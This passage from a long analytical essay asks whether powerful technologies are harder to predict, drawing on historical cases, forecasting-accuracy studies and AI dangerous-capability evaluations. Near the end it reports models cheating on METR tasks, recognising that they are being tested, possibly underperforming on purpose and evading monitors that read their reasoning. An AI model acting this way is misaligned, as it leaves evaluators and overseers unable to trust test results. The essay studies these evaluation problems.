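Greater power clearly reduces how long people can safely wait to act. Nielsen quotes a contrast that Bostrom drew in 2002. For ozone-destroying chemicals, a ban may be good enough even if some people break it, because a few illegal refrigerators do little damage. For machines that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach could end humanity. In that case, evidence of harm would be useless even if it arrived on the first day. Parson makes a similar point about pollution, where regulators usually start late and catch up. He counts this as success only if nature does not collapse suddenly in the meantime.

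### Which risks people have managed well

Parson thinks history clearly refutes a literal reading of the dilemma, which implies that nobody can control the risks of technology. He finds that the difficulty of controlling them varies a great deal, and describes three kinds of risk that people have managed fairly well.

Parson includes new technologies that cause harm in familiar ways. A new industrial process may be unlike any earlier one, but chemists can still identify its emissions and predict many of their effects. Regulation still tends to lag. He says that people put millions of dirty cars on the road before they started cleaning them up, but that controls on such risks have generally caught up.

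People have also successfully managed complex systems where a failure would be disastrous, such as airlines and nuclear power stations. Their operators often can't calculate the risk reliably, but they can build several layers of protection into the equipment and training. There are relatively few operators to supervise, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules in principle.

Nuclear power is an important test of Collingridge's dilemma because he saw it as the strongest example. Parson reports that radiation from the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 is projected to cause almost no deaths among the public, although the evacuation at Fukushima killed about 50 people. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster killed roughly 35 people soon afterwards, and by one estimate about 4,000 more will die early from cancer. By comparison, pollution from American coal-fired power stations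 killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone.

These figures suggest that people can manage a powerful technology well because its dangers frighten them. They are weaker evidence about the rarest and worst accidents, which a few decades of operation may not reveal. Parson also considers the risks from nuclear waste and from the diversion of material to weapons unresolved. Collingridge had other complaints about nuclear power that a good safety record doesn't address, including how long it takes to build and how much money is lost if the decision turns out to be wrong.

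Parson's remaining successes involve extreme risks from scientific research itself, which are easier to control because governments fund much of the work and researchers know one another. The best-known case is recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s, some of the scientists developing it feared that modified bacteria might escape and spread disease. They paused certain experiments, then met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under strict containment. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules in 1976 and began relaxing them before the end of the decade, as experience and further experiments suggested the danger was much smaller than many had feared.

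Early assessment can therefore err towards too much caution, which slows research. The original rules may still have been reasonable, just as buying insurance can be reasonable even if the house never burns down. Parson allows that the scientists may just have been lucky, because they knew so little when they decided to proceed. Still, the rules were easy to correct, because laboratories kept working under containment and produced the evidence for relaxing them. A complete ban would have produced much less evidence.

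People have managed some risks less well, including those that cause harm through a newly discovered mechanism, as CFCs did. At first, people sincerely disagree about whether the mechanism is real, and the companies threatened by the discovery have a reason to prolong the argument. Parson expects the newness of the mechanism to be a better predictor of difficulty and delay than the newness of the technology.

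Risks are also hard to manage when they depend mainly on how people react to a technology. Parson suggests that this is more likely with general-purpose capabilities, such as smartphones or techniques for altering genes. He also sees difficulty with technologies that have no clear boundaries. The terms "AI" and "nanotechnology", for example, each cover many activities with different risks, so a rule can easily cover too much or too little. Both points support the view that technologies with a wide range of uses are harder to assess. The success with nuclear power is evidence against the view that technologies with larger effects are also harder to assess.

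### Choosing technologies that stay cheap to correct

Collingridge recommended responding to his dilemma by choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply after finding a mistake. He did not think better forecasting would solve it. He called a decision corrigible if people can easily discover and fix an error in it, and he called the cost of applying the fix its control cost. If nobody knows the control cost in advance, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs, so that less money is lost if the choice turns out to be wrong.

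Suppose a country can build one large power station for $1,000 million or ten small ones for $120 million each. The large one is cheaper if all goes well. But suppose there is a chance *q* that the technology will prove unacceptable, and that operating two small stations is enough to find out. The country would then stop after spending $240 million. The expected cost of the small stations, in millions of dollars, is

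1,200(1 − *q*) + 240*q* = 1,200 − 960*q*

This is less than 1,000 whenever *q* is above about 21%. The country only needs to judge roughly how likely it is to change its mind, without foreseeing what might go wrong. Collingridge accepted that flexibility means giving up some economies of scale. He also identified signs of inflexibility that people can check in advance, such as a long construction time, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

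Genus and Stirling complain that writers often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with these remedies. On their reading, Collingridge wanted people to judge technologies by qualities they can observe now, such as flexibility and reversibility, rather than by predicted consequences. He also wanted the people affected by a technology to help correct mistakes, because experts who work for its developers tend to be too optimistic. But he did not explain how to decide who is affected, or how to give those people influence over more powerful interests. Genus and Stirling also see a tension between his preference for small steps and the rapid, large-scale action that problems such as climate change seem to need.

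Liebert and Schmidt raise a more basic objection, that taking his criteria seriously could stop people from developing new technologies at all. They are more hopeful about early assessment, because much modern research has a practical purpose from the start and people can debate that purpose before any product exists. Such debate would help most when a technology ends up being used as its developers intended, so it would have helped little with the laser.

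Testing a technology on a small scale before releasing it widely is another way to limit the damage from mistakes. Andrews describes how drug companies test a new medicine on animals, then on a few volunteers, then on many, and keep monitoring it after it goes on sale. Social media companies tend to run local trials only to check that a product works technically, and then release it to everyone. Staged testing is much less useful for a harm like ozone depletion, which small trials can't reveal and nobody would have known to look for.

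Parson argues that when the stakes are high and waiting for evidence is too dangerous, governments may need to impose controls before they know exactly which ones are right. They would then need to be able to tighten or loosen the rules as they learned more, as American officials did with recombinant DNA. He acknowledges that this would shift power from elected bodies to technical experts, and that people would reasonably ask how to hold those experts accountable.

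Several of Collingridge's criteria favour cheap, small-scale technologies, but Sandberg found that bans were most likely to hold on technologies that need large, visible facilities. When Parson was writing, gene-editing kits were going on sale for about $200, and enthusiasts expected thousands of hobbyists to use them at home. Each hobbyist would lose very little by stopping, but a government that discovered a danger would have to find them all.

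## Whether the historical record shows that power reduces predictability

The claim that power makes a technology harder to predict would look weak if people had foreseen the effects of a very powerful technology, or if modest techniques had surprised them just as badly. There are examples of both, but they are not a random sample.

### What physicists foresaw about nuclear weapons

In March 1940, more than five years before the first nuclear explosion, two refugee physicists in Britain explained how to build an atomic bomb and what it would do. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, expected one bomb to destroy the centre of a big city and release radioactive material that could kill people several miles downwind. They thought no shelter would protect a large population, so the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of a British one. According to the American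 Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, they described fallout and nuclear deterrence before anyone had isolated a gram of the necessary uranium.

Frisch and Peierls were less accurate about the numbers. They estimated that about one pound of uranium-235 would be enough, but the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, well over a hundred times as much. They expected the separation plant to be small enough to escape notice, but the American plants at Oak Ridge employed tens of thousands of people. However, they said the critical size was their one real uncertainty and that a larger value would make the bomb harder to build, so readers knew where the forecast was most likely to fail.

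Frisch and Peierls also thought that civilian deaths might make the bomb unsuitable for Britain to use. Generalist Academy's *The atom bomb memo* (2022) says they misjudged what the Allies were willing to do.

Five years later, scientists in Chicago who were helping to build the bomb wrote a secret report on its political consequences. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) warned that secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years, because foreign physicists already knew the basic facts. The scientists expected that, without an international agreement, an arms race would start no later than the morning after the bomb's first demonstration. They thought rivals might need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

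The Franck Report of June 1945 underestimated how fast nuclear weapons would improve. It expected a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT in ten years, but the first nuclear test, five weeks later, was already about that powerful. Less than nine years after the report, the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test was 750 times as powerful as the bomb it had forecast. The report did not mention hydrogen bombs, though physicists on the Manhattan Project had discussed them since 1942.

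Their main strategic fear has not come true either. They thought an enemy might be overwhelmingly tempted to launch a surprise attack, and that without an agreement, the only apparent protection was to scatter American industry and city populations across the country. The United States never dispersed them on anything like the scale proposed, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This doesn't prove that the fear was unreasonable. If each of those 81 years counts as one trial, the rule of three shows only that the risk of nuclear war was below about 4% a year, with 95% confidence.

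These forecasts are still good evidence against the prediction claim when power means the size of a technology's effect. The physicists had two advantages that forecasters of the laser lacked. They understood how the bomb would cause harm, and it had one obvious purpose. The sorting claim fits this case better. Everyone could see that the bomb was dangerous, but people still disagree about whether nuclear weapons have made the world safer by preventing another world war. As with missile shields, much of that disagreement is about how governments behave.

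### A hazard that nobody has made

Scientists have also identified a possible catastrophe from a technology that doesn't exist yet. Many of the molecules in living things have a "handedness", like a left or right glove, and a mirror bacterium would be built from the reversed versions. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread widely. They thought making one was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence showed it would be safe.

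The warning shows that experts can name a severe hazard from a very new technology in advance, but not that they have predicted the consequences correctly. Nobody will find out whether they have if everyone follows their advice.

The case also gives the sorting claim some support. Some of the scientists who signed the warning had worked towards making mirror cells, and they changed their minds after studying the risks. But this is only one case, and the novelty of mirror bacteria could explain it just as well.

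### Modest techniques with large effects

Leaded petrol was a much less powerful technology. In 1921, an engineer at General Motors found that a small amount of a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and drivers could buy petrol containing it from 1923. Cars then spread lead through cities worldwide, and researchers eventually linked even low exposure to lower intelligence in children. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

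People did foresee that leaded petrol could be dangerous, although they misjudged the size of the danger. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and several workers died making the additive in 1924. At a public conference the following year, health experts warned that exhaust fumes might slowly poison people in cities. They could not show how much harm small doses would do, and sales resumed.

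The shipping container was more of a surprise. In April 1956, the trucking businessman Malcom McLean shipped 58 large metal boxes from Newark to Houston. Anyone could see that lifting a whole box was cheaper than loading its contents by hand. Kline and Rosenberg say union resistance was the main barrier to containers, so dockworkers evidently foresaw some of the consequences too. Fewer people foresaw that cheap shipping would help companies move manufacturing to other continents, or that the old docks in London and Manhattan would lose nearly all their cargo. New York City kept spending money on conventional piers for years.

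These two cases show that a technology that doesn't look powerful can still have large effects that people fail to predict. But modest techniques may not surprise people as often as powerful ones do, since thousands of others did roughly what everyone expected and few people write about them.

### Von Neumann's own forecasts

Von Neumann's 1955 essay provides another test, because he made forecasts about several technologies that he expected to be extremely powerful.

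Von Neumann's forecast about energy was wrong. He wrote that within a few decades energy might be as free as "the unmetered air", with coal and oil used mainly as raw materials for chemicals. People still burn both in enormous quantities. Farmer and Lafond (2015) report in *How predictable is technological progress?* that the cost of American nuclear electricity generally rose by a factor of two or three after the first commercial plant opened in 1956. For several decades, experts underestimated that cost by roughly a factor of three. The price of solar panels, which von Neumann did not mention, fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013.

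He was broadly right about automation. He had no doubt that computers would control industrial processes and help with logistical and economic planning, and they now do both. But his forecast was easier to get right because it gave no dates or quantities and said little about what automation would do to jobs or daily life.

On climate control, he expected that people would probably intervene in the atmosphere within a few decades, on a scale difficult to imagine in 1955. Some governments now seed clouds to produce rain, with disputed results, but nobody has deliberately changed the climate of a region. He was also too confident that scientists would soon predict the effects of such interventions in detail. In the 1960s, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that tiny errors in measuring the atmosphere grow quickly, which limits detailed weather forecasts to about two weeks, though scientists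 can predict average conditions much further ahead.

Von Neumann also wrote that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. He used this as evidence that people could control the climate, and did not list continued warming among the coming dangers. Although he understood the mechanism of a major harm, he didn't forecast the harm.

His worst forecasts concerned the technologies he seems to have considered most powerful, but this may not support the prediction claim, because other forecasters of the period were also too optimistic about most things. In *The future is not what it used to be*, Kay (1998) argues that anyone who extended past rates of progress from 1966 would have expected far too much change in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics. If forecasters are too optimistic about everything, their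 most ambitious forecasts will tend to fail most often, even if a technology's power has no effect on its predictability.

### Studies of forecasting accuracy

Researchers have also scored large sets of forecasts, a method that depends less on which stories people remember. One set comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate these forecasts, and they judged that fewer than half had come true on time.

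Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, estimates that Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were about 45% accurate. The successes included direct satellite broadcasts to homes and widespread business use of computers, while the worst-rated forecasts included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident, though he admits that their wording is ambiguous and that nobody asked other experts at the time to judge the same list.

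*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) found much higher accuracy. It assessed 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources written between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. About two years before the forecasts fell due, ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world. The average accuracy was 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1.

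Fye and colleagues found far lower accuracy than Kott and Perconti did, in a broader set of technology forecasts. According to Kott and Perconti, 38–39% of the forecasts in that set for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for longer periods. Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from the scoring. Fye and colleagues required an event to happen within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted date. For example, an invention predicted in 1995 for 2015 had to appear between 2009 and 2021. If it arrived in 2005, the forecast would count as a failure under this rule but as a success under Kott and Perconti's.

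*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) also tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen. Forecasts that got the timing wrong were as likely to be too early as too late.

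The data came from a retrospective study that Carie Mullins, a co-author, prepared for the US Defense Department in 2012. New Space Economy's *BryceTech forecasting retrospective analysis and what it says about predicting technology* (2026) reports that the study warned against vague forecasts with no dates, measures or testable events. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Mullins set out to check at least 400 long-term forecasts for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the work, writes in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that its results were difficult to learn from, partly because of problems that also affect the earlier studies.

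None of these researchers appears to have compared accuracy across levels of power. They compared types of technology, and forecasts about computing were repeatedly among the most accurate. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, and Fye and colleagues found higher accuracy for computers and robots. Kott and Perconti report an average of 0.87 for technologies that handle information, such as sensors, and 0.65 for those with mainly physical effects, such as weapons and vehicles.

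Even if power is defined by destructive effect, the lower score for physical technologies is only weak evidence that power reduces predictability. Kott and Perconti's weakest category was weapons that hit targets in direct view, which averaged only 0.50. But four of its nine forecasts formed two contradictory pairs. For example, one source said there would be no laser weapons on ground vehicles or aircraft, while others said that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft. At most one forecast in each pair could be right, so the category could hardly have scored above 0.78 even if every other forecast had been perfect. Kott and Perconti also excluded nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which would have been the most useful for testing the claim.

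The results for computing are evidence against the claim, because few technologies have a wider range of uses. Albright's explanation is that computers were already improving and getting cheaper at a steady rate in 1967, so people could extend the trend. But these forecasts were mostly about what machines would be able to do. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that Americans had predicted the effects of technology significantly less accurately than the technological changes. This supports von Neumann's remark that people's first guesses about social effects are usually wrong, but it doesn't support the idea that power makes those guesses worse.

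All these scores also leave out what nobody predicted, so they are little help in measuring how much forecasters didn't know. Kott and Perconti consider this a more serious limitation than the difficulty of interpreting old forecasts.

### Whether faster progress is harder to predict

Farmer and Lafond come closest to comparing technologies by power, because they compare how fast costs fall. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 that were clearly getting cheaper. For various past dates, they then used the previous five yearly changes to forecast later costs, making 6,391 forecasts for up to 20 years ahead.

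In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a steady trend plus a random shock each year. The shocks accumulate, and forecasters can only estimate the trend from *m* past changes. The variance of the forecast error after *τ* years is therefore proportional to

*A* = *τ* + *τ*²/*m*

With *m* = 5, *A* is 1.2 after one year and 30 after ten. The typical error is therefore five times as large after ten years as after one (the square root of 30/1.2). Looking further ahead makes prediction much harder even when the technology stays the same.

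They also found that technologies that improve faster tend to have larger shocks. If *r* is the average yearly improvement and *K* is the typical size of a shock, both measured in logarithms, the relationship is approximately

*K* = 0.02 + 0.76*r*

A technology whose log cost falls by 0.05 a year (about 5%) has a typical shock of about 0.06, while one whose log cost falls by 0.5 a year (about 39%) has a typical shock of 0.40. If fast improvement is a sign of power, the cost of the more powerful technology is much harder to forecast.

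But the fast technology's shocks are smaller relative to its yearly improvement. They are about 0.8 times that improvement, compared with about 1.2 times for the slow technology. If the shocks follow a bell curve and the trend is known, the slow technology has about an 81% chance of being cheaper next year, and the fast one about 89%. A forecaster will therefore make larger errors about the fast technology's cost, but will more often be right about whether that cost rises or falls.

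Part of this relationship may exist because Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies that were clearly improving, which excludes slowly improving ones with large shocks. American maize, which they left out, got cheaper by about 2% a year but had typical shocks of 17%, about five times what the formula gives.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares this approach with forecasts based on a product's total output to date. The two methods usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so their agreement adds little evidence that either is right. Extending trends also works less well when people apply it to everything. Luu's *Futurist predictions*, an informal grading of well-known futurists, gives Ray Kurzweil, who relied heavily on exponential trends, an accuracy of 7%.

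As with the speed of computer chips, someone could forecast a technology's cost accurately without knowing what people would do with it.

### Separating power from other explanations

The historical cases differ in several ways besides the size of their effects. The table gives rough ratings based on what people could have known when they made their forecasts. "Size of effect" means the effect of a single use, "access" means how easily people could obtain or use the technology, and "feedback" means how soon its main effects would become visible.

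| Case | Size of effect | Range of uses | Novelty | Access | Feedback | What people foresaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1940–45 | Very large | Narrow | High | Very difficult | Fast for the blast, slow for politics | Most physical effects and the arms race |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Possibly very large | Uncertain | Very high | Not yet possible | None yet | A possible catastrophe, still unconfirmed |
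| Leaded petrol, 1920s | Small | Narrow | Moderate | Easy | Slow | The danger, but not its scale |
| Shipping container, 1956 | Small | Moderate | Low | Fairly easy | Fast for costs, slow for trade | Cheaper loading, but few wider effects |
| CFCs, 1930 | Small | Moderate | Moderate | Easy | Very slow | The benefits, but not the ozone damage |
| Laser, 1960 | Small | Wide | High | Difficult at first | Slow | Few of the later uses |

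People foresaw the main dangers best in the two cases with the largest effects, the bomb and mirror bacteria, which is the opposite of what we would expect if power made technologies harder to predict. One reason may be that a weapon able to destroy a city attracts more careful study than a petrol additive or refrigerant. But both were also hard to make, so few people could use them in unexpected ways. The worst surprises came from technologies that spread to many users, acquired many uses or had slow feedback.

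Six cases are too few to separate five explanations, especially when the cases were chosen because they are interesting. For example, novelty alone doesn't explain the surprises, because the container was hardly new and the bomb was very new, but it could still matter among technologies that are otherwise alike. The table also has no technology that combines very large effects with easy access, the combination Nielsen fears most, so these cases can't show whether that combination makes prediction much harder.

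### How the choice of cases affects the answer

As with the laser, whether the shipping container supports the claim that power reduces predictability depends on when we rate its power. It looked modest in 1956, so its surprising effects count against the claim. But if we rate it by its eventual effect on world trade, it was one of the most powerful technologies of the century, and the same surprises seem to support the claim.

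Rating technologies by their eventual impact can create a link between power and surprise where none existed beforehand. Suppose each technology's impact *I* is the sum of an expected impact *E* and a surprise *S*. The two are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, and the average surprise is zero. By construction, technologies that people expect to be powerful are no harder to predict than others. If the average impact is 50, the average surprise among technologies with impact *I* is

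(*I* − 50)/2

Technologies that end up with an impact of 90 therefore exceeded expectations by 20 on average. A historian who studied only these would conclude that powerful technologies tend to surprise people. Technologies that end up with an impact of 10 fell short of expectations by 20 on average, so forecasters were just as wrong about them. But few people write histories of inventions that had little impact, so the second group is easy to overlook.

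Memorable quotations distort the record in a similar way. An IBM president who saw no large market for computers makes a better story than an engineer who correctly predicted a small improvement in pumps, so the stories people repeat include too many failed forecasts about technologies that later became important.

Successful forecasts can be memorable too. People still read Frisch and Peierls partly because they were right, but Admiral Leahy, who said the bomb would never go off, also had some expertise. A government that heard both opinions before the first test would have had to decide whom to believe. Measuring how predictable the bomb was would require a sample of what informed people expected at the time, including those who expected nothing.

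Hindsight makes the historical record harder to judge, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The harm from leaded petrol now seems an inevitable result of burning a known poison in millions of engines. But in 1925, officials heard both warnings of that harm and assurances from the industry, and they had no good measurements of what small doses would do. The habit of collecting famous mistakes has the opposite effect, making past technologies look less predictable than they were, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

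## What safety tests can establish about more capable AI models

AI developers test their products for danger more systematically than the makers of lasers or refrigerants did. Before releasing a new model, companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, check whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They have done this for a long series of increasingly capable models, so people can compare their verdicts on weaker and stronger versions of much the same technology. These comparisons are closer to a fair test of the sorting claim than the historical cases are, although the companies are judging their own products.

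### How a dangerous-capability test works

Testers start with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

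Testers then choose tasks that represent the danger, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and try to get the model's best performance on them. They give it tools, adjust its set-up, allow many attempts, and often switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse. Without this effort, which testers call elicitation, a dangerous model could look harmless. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a non-profit in California that tests AI models, describes its process. Staff first adjust the set-up using a small group of tasks, then run the model six times on each task in a larger group and review any suspicious runs. This usually takes at least one or two weeks.

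Finally, the testers have to infer from the results whether the model is below the threshold, above it, or impossible to place.

Easy tasks are enough to clear a weak model. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would complete an easy task 98% of the time and a harmless one 50% of the time. If the model fails the task, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 0.4%. If it completes the task, the chance only rises to about 18%, so the testers need a harder task.

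Harder tests can take months to build and may soon become too easy. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The test clearly separates GPT-5.6 Sol from the two newer models, but it can separate those two only by how quickly and cheaply they succeed. AISI said its results show the models' minimum abilities, not their limits.

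### How OpenAI's verdicts changed

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can use a web browser and other software to carry out tasks. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry, without definitive evidence that it had crossed the threshold for that level. In February 2026, OpenAI took the same precaution in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming.

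On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, but kept testing the model. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the threshold. It was the first model OpenAI had judged to do so.

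Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the flaws in its training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks on both.

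This is stronger evidence than any run of failed attempts, which could only put an upper limit on the model's success rate, by the rule of three. OpenAI still had to use some judgement, because its definition requires flaws in "many" critical systems and its published examples are one browser and one operating system.

These verdicts support the claim that more powerful technologies are harder to sort, but only over part of the capability range. OpenAI had the most trouble with models near a threshold, as one would expect, and no longer had trouble once Astra was far enough past it. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the effect of tools for finding software flaws is likewise least certain at intermediate levels of power.

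OpenAI has no level above Critical, so its thresholds can't register further increases in danger. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that there should perhaps be another level. Outside testers gave mixed evidence on how much GPT-6.2 Astra had improved over GPT-6 Astra. AISI placed the newer model at the frontier in cybersecurity, but the testing company Irregular found no improvement.

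When test results are inconclusive, a developer can also treat the model as dangerous, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent. Users then bear some of the burden. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may block legitimate activity as suspected misuse, even work unrelated to cybersecurity.

### Chemical and biological thresholds

Anthropic had a similar experience when assessing the risk of biological weapons. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 says the company could not rule out that the model had reached the level requiring "ASL-3" safeguards, so the company released the model with them. MCNAIR, a group that published an outside review of the later model Claude Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic now treats several models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological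 weapons.

The open question is therefore whether a model has crossed a higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons and the work of expert researchers. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

That verdict depends on how Anthropic words the threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording was about helping moderately resourced teams that had expert support. The newer wording requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, not a substantive revision. But a model could plausibly help a team of experts a great deal without being able to replace the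 best of them, and it would then be above the threshold under the earlier wording and below it under the newer one. Verdicts from different times are comparable only if the threshold stayed the same.

The tests may also be falling behind the models. As far as MCNAIR's reviewers know, Anthropic last introduced a new automated test for CB-2 in May 2026, with Claude Opus 4.8. The reviewers want Anthropic to develop more tests with outside groups, run more trials with people, and commission independent assessments.

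Anthropic now relies less on thresholds for ruling dangerous abilities in or out and more on assessing a model's overall risk, according to a summary of *Section 2* of its Claude Mythos Preview system card. One way to assess that risk is to compare the model with earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low risk of acting against its developers' intentions. This comparison saves work, but if Anthropic was wrong about Fable 5, it may repeat the mistake with Opus 5.

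### When a model outgrows the tasks

METR measures a more general ability, which helps it judge whether a model could automate AI research or escape human control. It estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. Staff estimate how long people need for each task, then fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. If *t* is the human time and *h* is the time horizon, a curve of this kind has the form

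*P*(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time.

Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the method needs hard tasks that the model fails as well as easy ones that it completes. Suppose *β* is 1 and the longest tasks available are five that take people 16 hours each. A model with a time horizon of 48 hours would complete 3.75 of them on average, and a model with a time horizon of 144 hours would complete 4.5. The second model has three times the time horizon but completes less than one extra task on average. Running each task six times helps only a little, because a model tends to get the same result each time. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its time horizon and always failed at another third.

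METR was in roughly this position when it tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, and METR could say only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Its results for GPT-5.6 Sol were even less certain. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. Cheating here means exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. The estimate depends on how METR counts those runs:

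| Model | METR's estimate (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.7 | 1.25 to 5.8 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 5 to 66 | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 | 8.5 to 55 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs discarded | 71 | 13 to 11,400 | 877 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | Over 270 | Not given | Not given |

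All the later intervals are wider than the one METR gave for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, though they do not widen steadily from one model to the next. METR does not consider any of its three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust.

Some of the uncertainty is about how long people take to do the tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including uncertainty about human times widens the intervals by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raises the time horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between individuals would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would hardly change their rate of growth.

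METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. This approach is reasonable for a typical new model, but a trend is little help in detecting a model far ahead of it, which is the kind testers most need to identify.

METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Models remained weak at tasks requiring judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

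### When a model recognises the test

Test results can also mislead if a model behaves differently because it is being tested. Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. A sufficiently capable AI model may infer from its surroundings that it is being tested, without being programmed to do so, and might then hide an ability or avoid behaviour that it would show elsewhere.

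In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR thought it unlikely that GPT-5 was underperforming on purpose. It based this partly on an AI review of the model's written reasoning and partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist, and predicted that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work. By June 2026, METR had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the test environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. OpenAI later found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and the newer model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Reading a model's reasoning may therefore become less useful as models become more capable and testers need it more.

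In the earlier example, a dangerous model failed the easy test 2% of the time, and a failure left only a 0.4% chance that the model was dangerous. If a dangerous model failed 20% of the time, because it held back or because testers elicited its abilities poorly, that chance would be about 4%.

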